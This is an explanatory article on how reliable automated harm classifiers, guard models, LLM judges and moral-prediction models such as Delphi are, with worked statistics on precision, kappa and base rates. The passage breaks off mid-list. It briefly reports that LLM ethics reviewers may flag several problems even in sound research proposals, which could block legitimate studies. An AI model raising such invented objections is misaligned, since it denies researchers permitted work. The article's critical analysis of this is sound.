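# How Reliable Are Automated Judges of Harm and Ethics When They Replace Human Review?

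## What is an automated judge of harm, and where does it replace people?

An automated judge of harm is a program that labels text or images as harmful, safe or ethically acceptable. Social media companies use these programs to find and remove posts. AI developers use them to score their models' output and to decide what those models learn from. Websites long relied on hired moderators and user reports, and many still do, but programs now make a large share of decisions without human review. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* cites an analysis of the European Union's database of moderation decisions, in which automated tools made 97% of detections of possibly rule-breaking content on major platforms. More than half of the platforms' removal decisions were fully automated. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) write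 that these systems have become increasingly central to enforcement, while many safeguards that researchers and civil society asked for remain incomplete.

A film review might include the line "At last, a film where the dykes win." Many lesbians call themselves dykes, but other people still use the word as a slur, so the same sentence could be praise from a lesbian critic or mockery from a hostile viewer.

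An automated judge gives the line a score, say 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The site's operator has already picked a threshold, the score above which content counts as harmful, so the line counts as harmful if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.8. The operator also picks the action that follows. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, found the scores of a single judge used in quite different ways. The newspaper El País alerted commenters to a problem before they posted, the comment service Disqus put a tag on the human moderator's screen, and other software could publish low-scoring comments with no human review. A judge whose verdict takes effect without human review is a sole gate. Escalation means sending selected cases, for instance those near the threshold, to a person.

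### Four kinds of judge

The oldest kind of automated judge is the blocklist, a list of words whose presence alone causes a text to be removed. A person writes the list, so nothing is learned from data. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the makers of C4, a large collection of web text used to train many language models, dropped every document containing any entry on a public list of "bad words". If the noun in the film review is on such a list, the filter removes the whole page, including the plot summary. A blocklist ignores how a writer uses a word. Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times in a set of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or some other animal. Blocklists also miss insults made of ordinary words.

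A classifier uses examples instead of the typed list. People label many texts, and a program adjusts itself until its scores come close to their labels. The best-known classifier of harmful text is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it.

Perspective's labels came from paid crowd workers. According to Rieder and Skop, workers first took a test on examples with known answers, and then at least ten of them rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it. Some of the comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reprints a rating form of the same design. It asks whether the comment contains swear words, insults, threats or hatred of a group,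 and then gives the main instruction: "Please rate the toxicity level of this comment." The options are very toxic, toxic, not sure and not toxic. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, unreasonable or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave the discussion.

The public definition is stricter than the workers' version, a mismatch that Hartmann and colleagues point out. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave a discussion. Under the workers' version, a rater could mark the film review toxic for its noun alone, even while believing that it would drive nobody away.

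The votes then become one number. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains, and the classifier learns to predict the label for text that no rater has read. In the version that Rieder and Skop describe, the program first turned each word into a long row of numbers, with similar rows for words used in similar ways. A neural network then linked combinations of those rows to the labels. Jigsaw describes the output as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, which is different from how bad the comment is. However, Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half of the comments were toxic. Ordinary forums do not have that proportion, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that 74 readers in 100 would object.

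Perspective receives only a short text, with no information about who wrote the film review, for whom, or in reply to what, so the critic and the hostile viewer get the same score. Single words can also strongly affect the score. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because words like "gay" were disproportionately common in the toxic training comments. Jigsaw published the failure and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing such words to rebalance the training data.

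Classifiers were still an advance on word lists. Arnett and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective is more accurate than rule-based filters. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports that the first Perspective model, trained on 100,000 comments with ten ratings each, matched the combined accuracy of three human annotators.

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on December 31, 2026, partly because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Much of the newer work uses language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples, to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms. The first version of Meta's Llama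 Guard had six categories of harm, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026). *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that the later Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

A guard model is thus trained first on general text and then on labelled safety examples. The prompt lists the harms in ordinary language. To change the list, an operator has to reword the prompt or fine-tune the model again, according to *Opir* (2026). Hartmann and colleagues consider the written policy an improvement on Perspective, though whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition of harm. The model may not flag a harm that the list omits. The critic's identity is also missing unless somebody puts it in the text.

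The newest kind, the LLM judge, is a general language model that gets a prompt but no special training for the job. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) prints a prompt that supplies Perspective's definition of toxicity and requires the model to rate a comment from 0 to 100, replying only with the number. A second version adds the earlier comment to which the writer was replying. Jigsaw wrote the definition for its own classifier, and the prompt reuses it almost unchanged. An LLM judge can work without labelled examples, though the same study also tried putting 8 or 16 of them in the prompt. What the model has learned about rudeness comes from its general training, which an operator can seldom inspect. It can use context if the operator supplies it, so the line about the dykes may get a different score when the prompt includes the whole review and the byline. Given only the sentence, the LLM judge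 has no more information about the speaker than Perspective did.

Developers often combine these kinds of judge. Arnett and colleagues wanted to filter old books and newspapers, but classifiers trained on modern web text work badly on them. They labelled a handful of passages by hand, used those to refine a prompt for the language model Llama 3.1, and had the model label two million samples. They then trained a small classifier on about 640,000 of these labelled samples. Human judgement entered mainly through the prompt and the few passages used to refine it.

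### Three uses

Jigsaw built Perspective to moderate posts, and at its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. Language models have since been used for moderation too. ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* lists automated removal, detecting user behaviour and notifying users among their tasks.

The second use is scoring what AI models write. During testing, a developer gives a model difficult requests and an automated judge marks each answer, so the safety score is in effect a count of the judge's verdicts. The test suite HarmBench has two such judges of its own, which *ExpGuard* (2026) lists alongside the guard models. Once a model is in use, a guard model can check users' requests and the model's replies in real time. The reason for checking, according to *GLiGuard* (2026), is that even models trained to behave safely remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that people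 craft to get around that training.

The third use is in training-data filters, which select the documents or images a model will learn from. Arnett and colleagues sort most text filters into lists of banned web addresses, lists of banned words, and classifiers. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that filtered training text with Perspective and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

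Mistakes are much easier to notice in some of these uses than in others. The critic whose review disappears from a website may notice and complain. If a training-data filter drops the same review, she will probably never know. If the developer later grades the finished model with the same tool, they cannot learn from the grade what the filter removed. Hartmann and colleagues make this last point about Perspective.

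### Why replace people?

The most commonly given reason for automating review is volume. Jigsaw argued for Perspective on the grounds that good discussions need moderators, who often have to read every comment, and that this does not scale. Another reason is speed. Perspective responds in about a tenth of a second, fast enough to warn commenters while they are still writing, which no human moderator could do across a large site.

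Cost is another reason to use automated judges. Perspective was free. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that language models have taken over half of Meta's human review requests. Insiders say the main aim is to save money, which Meta denies. TikTok is also cutting moderators in favour of AI (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

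The remaining reason is to protect the reviewers. Rieder and Skop note that moderators often risk serious psychological harm, and RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes people who helped train moderation models, often suffered for it, and now seem likely to lose their jobs to those models. Automation can also reduce how much abuse people see without replacing them. When Goyal and colleagues needed human ratings of 25,500 comments, they used Perspective to pick the sample so that at most 30% of it scored above 0.6, which gave the raters less abuse to read.

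These are good reasons, but they would all apply equally to a judge that was often wrong. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation because machine learning models "will always make some mistakes".

### Counting the mistakes

Counting a judge's mistakes requires a set of right answers. The usual substitute is a reference label, a human label that often comes from a majority vote. If six of ten raters find the film review toxic, its reference label is "harmful", and the four dissenting ratings don't affect the count of mistakes. The table compares an imaginary judge with reference labels on 1,000 posts.

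| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 15 acceptable posts that the judge flags are false positives. The 15 harmful posts that it passes are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, also 5 of 20 here, though the two figures usually differ. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful before filtering, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. When the base rate is this low, a judge can flag more acceptable posts than harmful ones even if it wrongly flags only 1.5% of acceptable posts, as this one does.

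Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. A higher threshold flags fewer posts, which tends to raise precision but cannot raise recall. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* tuned its Perspective threshold against 3,000 tweets that people were paid to label. Many other studies skipped this step. Hartmann and colleagues found ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, often unreported, throughout the research that relied on Perspective.

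The same table also shows why raw agreement misleads. Read it now as two judges of equal standing, human or automated. Both flag 5 items, each flags 15 others alone, and neither flags the remaining 965. They agree on 970 of 1,000 items, or 97%, which sounds excellent. But each judge flags only 2% of the items, and two judges who flagged 2% at random would already agree most of the time. By luck alone both would flag an item with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, which makes 0.9608 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually fill:

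kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Researchers also use kappa to set thresholds. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses the cutoff between toxic and acceptable that gives the highest kappa on a set of comments kept for tuning.

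Cohen's kappa compares two judges at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the counts above, it is almost identical to kappa. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, which suits a scale like the one Perspective's raters used, where "toxic" against "very toxic" is a smaller disagreement than "not toxic" against "very toxic".

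## Can a model learn what people find morally acceptable?

Perspective and the guard models label content against a definition of toxicity or a list of harms. Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, predicts whether people would find an everyday act acceptable, which is a much broader task. Its developers trained it on human labels, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, so Delphi shows how well that method works for moral questions in general.

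### The Delphi experiment

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained Delphi on a collection they named the Norm Bank. It holds 1.7 million moral judgements, mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. The team assembled it from four existing datasets:

- Social Chemistry supplied about 1.5 million entries, built from rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others".
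- Moral Stories supplied 144,000, from short narratives in which a character acts well or badly.
- Social Bias Frames supplied 28,000, from social media posts that raters had checked for offensive content. The team rewrote each post as an act of saying or posting something.
- ETHICS supplied 21,000, from everyday scenarios with a clear right answer.

A program generated many of the 1.7 million entries from other entries, so people made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements. For instance, it turned the rule about feelings into the statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", paired with the answer "no, it is kind". It also added copies with altered punctuation and word forms.

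Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team started from UNICORN, a version with extra training on common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. After further training on the Norm Bank, Delphi classifies a described act as good, bad or a matter of discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude".

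For the main test, the team sampled 1,000 items kept out of training and had three crowd workers rate Delphi's answer to each one. A majority found the answer plausible for 92.8% of the items. This test is somewhat lenient, since a rater may find an answer plausible but not be inclined to give it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored 60.2% on the same kind of test, or 82.8% when the prompt included example judgements. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples.

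Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements, and that developers need to teach this explicitly. But the comparison favours Delphi, which had already trained on a huge number of items in the same format and from the same sources as the test items. GPT-3 gained more than 20 points from a few examples, so much of its shortfall probably came from unfamiliarity with the format and with these raters' habits. GPT-4 was given no examples. Both GPT models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, and the rest added about six points, so most Norm Bank items seem easy for any model with a decent grasp of language.

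The team's philosophical justification comes from John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". He suggested presenting many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements, rather than deriving verdicts from a principle, as moral philosophers often do. The patterns would reveal values that people hold but may never have spelled out. The procedure was impractical at the time, and Rawls never carried it out. Jiang and colleagues think crowdsourcing and neural networks have now made it feasible.

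The team prefers learning from people's verdicts to using written rules, partly because rules conflict. Lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying, but telling the truth breaks the rule against hurting loved ones, and a program has no conclusive way to decide which rule matters more. The other reason is that rule writers build in their own values. A large set of other people's verdicts leaves less room for that, though the team admits it still made some value-laden choices.

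### Small changes to a case

The best evidence for Delphi is how its verdicts change with added detail. Its verdict is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and wrong again for killing a bear to please a child. Throwing a metal ball gets "dangerous", and throwing a meat ball gets "rude". A blocklist could not make these distinctions. The Delphi team also wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context and compared Delphi's verdicts with people's. When an added detail made people more or less approving, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the change.

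Delphi does much worse on strange requests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes makes mistakes people rarely make, on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs." In another of their examples, Delphi judged "mass genocide for greater good" neutral but "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" negative, although the two phrases mean the same thing. Delphi may have learned to treat a nice-sounding purpose as an excuse, without weighing the purpose against the act. That can't be the full explanation, since pleasing a child also sounds nice and did not excuse killing the bear.

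*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) systematically tested a different model for this kind of weakness, using Moral Stories, one of Delphi's four sources. Each story has a social norm, a situation, an intention, an action and a consequence, and a classifier has to label the action moral or immoral. The best classifier reported with the dataset was 99.8% accurate. Part of that score comes from seeing the consequence, since accuracy was 84% with the action alone. Fitzgerald took a similar classifier, which scored 99.55% on the original test items, and made a contrast set, a set of test items with small, deliberate edits.

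| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| Swap names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| Replace the social norm | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Add wording that suggests a verdict | No | 328 | 71.7% |
| Change a fact in the story | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The edits in the bottom row were often only three to five words long. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes. The norm against pressuring people to smoke no longer applies, so the correct label flips. A classifier that ignored these edits would score close to zero, and one that always responded correctly would score close to 100%. This one got about half right. When the edit changed an object, as with the cigarettes, accuracy was 26%, though there were only 23 such items.

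The wording edits didn't change the facts of the stories. Accuracy was 77% when a sentence stated the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and 59% when the wording only hinted at a verdict. Fitzgerald suggests that hints lower accuracy more because they imply a different background to the story. Throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children", for example, makes it sound as if someone was ready to collect them.

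A single author wrote the edits and reversed the labels, and other people might agree with the classifier on some of them. The classifier was also built on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than Delphi's, so Delphi might have done better. Still, the contrast set makes it hard to treat the 99.8% score as a measure of moral understanding. The original test items resembled the training stories so closely that the classifier could score almost perfectly without using the facts that decide a case.

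Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that when general language models chose between two options in a moral dilemma, their answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that biases in how earlier studies presented the options had distorted those studies' results, and they conclude that the studies' claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

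People's moral choices also depend on presentation. In a 2016 experiment by Francis and colleagues, participants resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. But virtual reality gives people a much fuller experience of the situation, whereas relabeling an option adds nothing morally relevant.

### Does an average of verdicts amount to ethics?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) would object to Delphi even if a later version fixed all of these mistakes. Their paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, responds to an early version from 2021, but they consider any model of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy".

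Some of their objections are about the data. The entries are short and leave out most of the context. For example, "Stealing money if you are bored" omits who is stealing, from whom and how much. Many entries are also not about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is true as health advice, but the drinker has done nothing unethical. It gave the same answer, "you shouldn't", for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, so its answers did not distinguish a medical question from a religious rule.

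The deeper objection concerns what a model can learn from such data even if the data are good. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ describes a situation, jₙ is the judgement a person gave, and p is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. The quantity shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the judgements people gave. At best, then, the model reproduces the judgements that the people in the dataset gave at the time.

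Talat and colleagues compare training a model on crowd workers' moral judgements with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a measurable weight that didn't depend on the guesses. They argue that moral questions have no answer of that kind, so an average of verdicts only describes what people think. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the prejudice. Slavery once had wide support too. Such views change when people argue against the majority. Talat and colleagues regard this arguing as the core of ethics, and a model that issues verdicts leaves no room for it. It is also unclear who is responsible for a bad verdict, since the crowd workers have no control over how the model recombines their answers and the model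 cannot be responsible for anything.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's moral judgments rather than prescribing what is right. They released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and write that Delphi is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions. They also reject the idea that morality is too personal to model, citing work in law, anthropology and psychology that finds a good deal of agreement across societies.

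Talat and colleagues had anticipated the first part of this reply. They argue that "You shouldn't" is advice, whatever the developers meant by it, and that a model producing advice about new situations is setting norms.

Which side is right depends on how the model is used. A sociologist could use Delphi to estimate what American crowd workers would answer, which would be a description that could be checked by asking them. But Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the next sentence in a story-writing program, and fine-tuned it to detect hate speech. In those roles, its judgments determine what people get to read. This is always true of an automated judge that removes posts, so its operator can't defend it as merely describing opinion.

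Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice on 8,094 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which paired 38 rights with 213 social groups. Delphi's answer differed from the expected one for 1.3% of the statements, most often those about groups such as poor or homeless people. Adding the word "should" reduced this to 0.2%, perhaps because "have the right" can also be read as describing the world as it is. Delphi is also limited by where its raters were located. Its answer for eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there find it offensive.

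The team's remedy also comes from Rawls, who by 1971 held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice correcting common judgements and sometimes being corrected by them. Jiang and colleagues tried two versions of the top-down part, in which principles correct judgements. In one, they collected about 78,000 queries from Delphi's public demo, many about gender, race or other identities, had people correct the answers, and retrained the model. Errors on the rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

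The other version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written rules. For "mass genocide for greater good", the system generates paraphrases and splits the phrase into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi gives a verdict on each. The system then adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, and marks every pair of verdicts that contradict each other. It keeps the set of verdicts that maximises this sum:

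(total weight of the verdicts it keeps) + (number of contradictory pairs from which it drops at least one verdict)

Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. The final answer is the majority among the verdicts that remain, which here is negative. This method raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the demo but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank items.

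The gains are modest, and using rules brings back the problem of who chooses them, which the team had hoped to reduce. Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's rules and say this is not an endorsement, but a different list could give different verdicts. But anyone can read and dispute a written rule, which they can't do with a model's 11 billion parameters. This provides some of the transparency that Talat and colleagues want.

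### Predicting a verdict and reasoning to one

A model could predict people's verdicts perfectly and still be bad at moral reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would not count as good at maths, because it would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

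They therefore tested the steps that lead to a verdict. Six language models and a group of lay people read short moral scenarios. They had to identify the features that mattered, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one on each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each system with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that system A beats system B is

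1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are their scores. The lay people's score is fixed at 0.

On 12 scenarios from published research, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. GPT-4o did best overall. Its score of 0.33 for identifying what mattered means raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's about 58% of the time.

But these scenarios contained few irrelevant details, and the models might have been trained on them. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 12 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded language and leaving the important features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the important features. The weakest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the lay people at this task in the first experiment. Its score of −0.35 corresponds to winning about 41% of the time. The other three models,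 including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from the lay people. Once they had picked out their features, all six models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did.

Real posts and messages are more like the second set of stories, because nobody tidies them up before a judge reads them. A high score on neat scenarios may therefore overstate how well a model would do in practice. The experiment also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer. The raters were lay people, who may have rewarded good style as well as good reasoning. Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment, but raters did not prefer their answers to those of lay people on any of the five tasks, either because philosophers are no better at these tasks or because the raters could not tell.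 All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Language models as research ethics reviewers

Research ethics review tests the same skill in practice. Before a study of people begins, a committee or an ethicist reads the plan and looks for moral problems. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, describes a study in which two trained ethicists and the free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed one real proposal of about 1,700 words. The proposal was to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online, and to analyse how the language in them had changed. Each ethicist wrote one report, and each model wrote five so that the researchers could see how much its answers varied.

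One ethicist raised five issues and the other raised ten, but only three appeared in both reports: bias in the data, the privacy of individuals and the vulnerability of children. All ten of the models' reports raised these three. They also discussed whether the researchers could justify not asking for consent, a question only one ethicist had raised.

Data security, conflicts of interest and how to publish the findings responsibly appeared only in the models' reports. Only the ethicists mentioned the environmental impact of the AI tools or asked whether collecting public videos counts as research on human subjects. That question is arguably the most fundamental, since the answer affects which rules apply. The models' reports also differed from each other, with bias in the selection of subjects appearing in every GPT-4o report and no Claude report.

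Hey and colleagues conclude that researchers could start benefiting from such reviews immediately. Their results show that a general language model can write a credible review and catch things a trained ethicist leaves out. But the agreement on the main issues is less impressive than it looks, because the instructions to both the ethicists and the models listed common categories of concern, including privacy, vulnerable populations and informed consent. A proposal to collect videos of children would bring these to mind anyway.

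The study also had no harmless proposal for comparison. Both models averaged 7.6 issues per report, and Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal itself. If so, a model might report seven or eight problems in a study that has none. Those would be false positives from a reviewer with the power to block research, and this experiment could not count them. It had no reference labels either, and because the two ethicists agreed on so little, it is not obvious where such labels would come from.

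Testing one proposal doesn't show how either model would handle a drug trial or a survey of prisoners. Audits of medical ethics have used more cases. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* describes 60 dilemmas that five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered three times. This design can show how often models contradict themselves and each other. However, it mainly measures whether models say yes or no to a proposed action, whereas an ethics reviewer must first find the problems.

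Hey and colleagues recommend using the models on early drafts, when a researcher can still easily change the plan, and want the researcher to remain responsible for the ethics of the study. They also warn that researchers who rely on a model may think less about ethics themselves, but they consider this a small risk because, in their view, most researchers in the field already think little about ethics.

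## What does a high validation score prove?

The ethics-review study lacked reference labels, but developers who plan to run an automated judge on a large collection usually create some. They pick a few hundred items, ask people to label them, take the majority vote and report how often the judge agrees with it. If the agreement is high, the judge labels everything else on its own.

### Two typical checks

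In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied how three language models answer risky questions in eight languages. They had far too many answers to read, so they had three larger models judge whether each one was harmful and took the majority verdict. They then compared these verdicts with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per language and found that agreement averaged about 94%.

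*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove "not safe for work" social media posts before showing the rest to paid raters. The model removed 1,937 of 89,383 posts. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had passed. Their kappa with each other was 0.65, lower than the model's kappa with either of them (0.70 and 0.86).

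This is good evidence for the model. It agreed with each researcher more than the researchers agreed with each other, so replacing one of them with the model would not have made the labels less consistent. But its accuracy was 93% by one researcher's labels and 85% by the other's, and we can't tell from the check whose labels were right.

Both checks used equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. This is practical because a random sample of 200 posts from the NSFW study would have included only about four that the model had flagged, too few to learn much from. But if researchers choose items by the judge's verdict, as Epstein and colleagues did, they can estimate only precision and the share of passed items that are harmful. They can't calculate recall from the sample alone, because it also depends on how many items the judge passed in total.

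The difference can be large. At 93% accuracy, the model and the researcher disagreed on 14 of the 200 posts. If seven of these were flagged posts and seven were passed posts, then 7% of the 87,446 posts that passed, about 6,100, would be NSFW. The filter would have correctly removed only about 1,800, giving it a recall of 23%. If all 14 were flagged posts, the researcher found no mistakes in the 100 that passed, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate the filter would have missed 2,600 posts, more than it caught. In this study a missed post only meant that a rater saw something unpleasant, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter.

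The multilingual figure has a similar problem. The judges marked 51% of one model's Hindi answers as harmful but 5% of another's Arabic answers, so a sample split evenly between harmful and harmless answers resembles the Hindi answers much more than the Arabic ones. The figure is also an average, so it could hide a much lower score in one language. Seven languages at 96% and one at 80% would give 94%.

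### When harm is rare

Researchers can also balance a sample by the human label, taking 100 items that people consider harmful and 100 that they consider acceptable. They can then measure recall and the false positive rate (the share of acceptable items that the judge flags), but not precision, because it depends on the base rate of harmful items.

Suppose a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On the balanced sample it flags 90 harmful items and 5 acceptable ones, so its precision is 95%. The developer then runs it on a million documents, of which 1% are harmful.

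| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The judge is right about 949,500 documents, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 9,000 of the 58,500 documents it flags are harmful, a precision of 15%. There are now 99 acceptable documents for every harmful one, so precision is low even though the judge has not become worse. For half of the flagged documents to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

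Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a judge that passed every document would be 99% accurate. Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on the use. If people review the flagged documents, they read 58,500 instead of a million and still see most of the harmful ones. If the judge alone decides what to delete, it deletes more than five acceptable documents for each harmful one.

Pinterest uses an LLM judge to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The judge labels a sample, and the team checks the judge against the majority vote of three human labels before relying on it. When 0.1% of views go to such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. The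 team therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum.

Pinterest's judge has run daily for over a year, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and with comparable decision quality. Dobi and colleagues add that most of its false positives are borderline posts that fall just short of breaking the rule. That is reassuring about this judge, but Pinterest uses it to measure content, not to remove it.

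### Correcting the total

An operator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them when estimating how much harmful content there is. If θ is the true base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share p that the judge flags is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful content it catches, and the second is the acceptable content it flags by mistake. Solving for θ gives

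θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this for LLM judges and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the example, the judge flags 5.85% of the documents, and the formula recovers the true base rate:

θ = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01

But suppose the operator believes that the false positive rate is 4% instead of 5%:

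θ = (0.0585 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) ≈ 0.0215

An error of one percentage point has more than doubled the estimate. A typical validation sample is too small to prevent this. If a judge flags 5 of 100 acceptable items, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, the formula gives a base rate of 4.4%. Above 5.85%, it gives a negative number. The operator would need human labels for roughly 7,600 acceptable items to know the false positive rate to within half a percentage point.

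Recent studies have run into these limits. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one false positive rate was based on only three human labels, and three of the four estimates that depended on it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. It must also assume that error rates measured on 164 pairs of review comments hold for all 65,704 pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero. There is also nothing to correct if the judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

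Even a perfect correction fixes only the count of harmful documents. The operator would know that about 10,000 of the million documents are harmful, but not which ones, so the correction wouldn't help an author whose document the judge wrongly removed.

### Could the model replace one of the raters?

An agreement score also lacks a natural pass mark. A kappa of 0.7 may be poor on an easy task and excellent on one where people themselves reach only 0.65. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual human raters. Their test needs at least three raters, who usually have to label between 50 and 100 items each. It works as follows:

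1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Count the items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and the items on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
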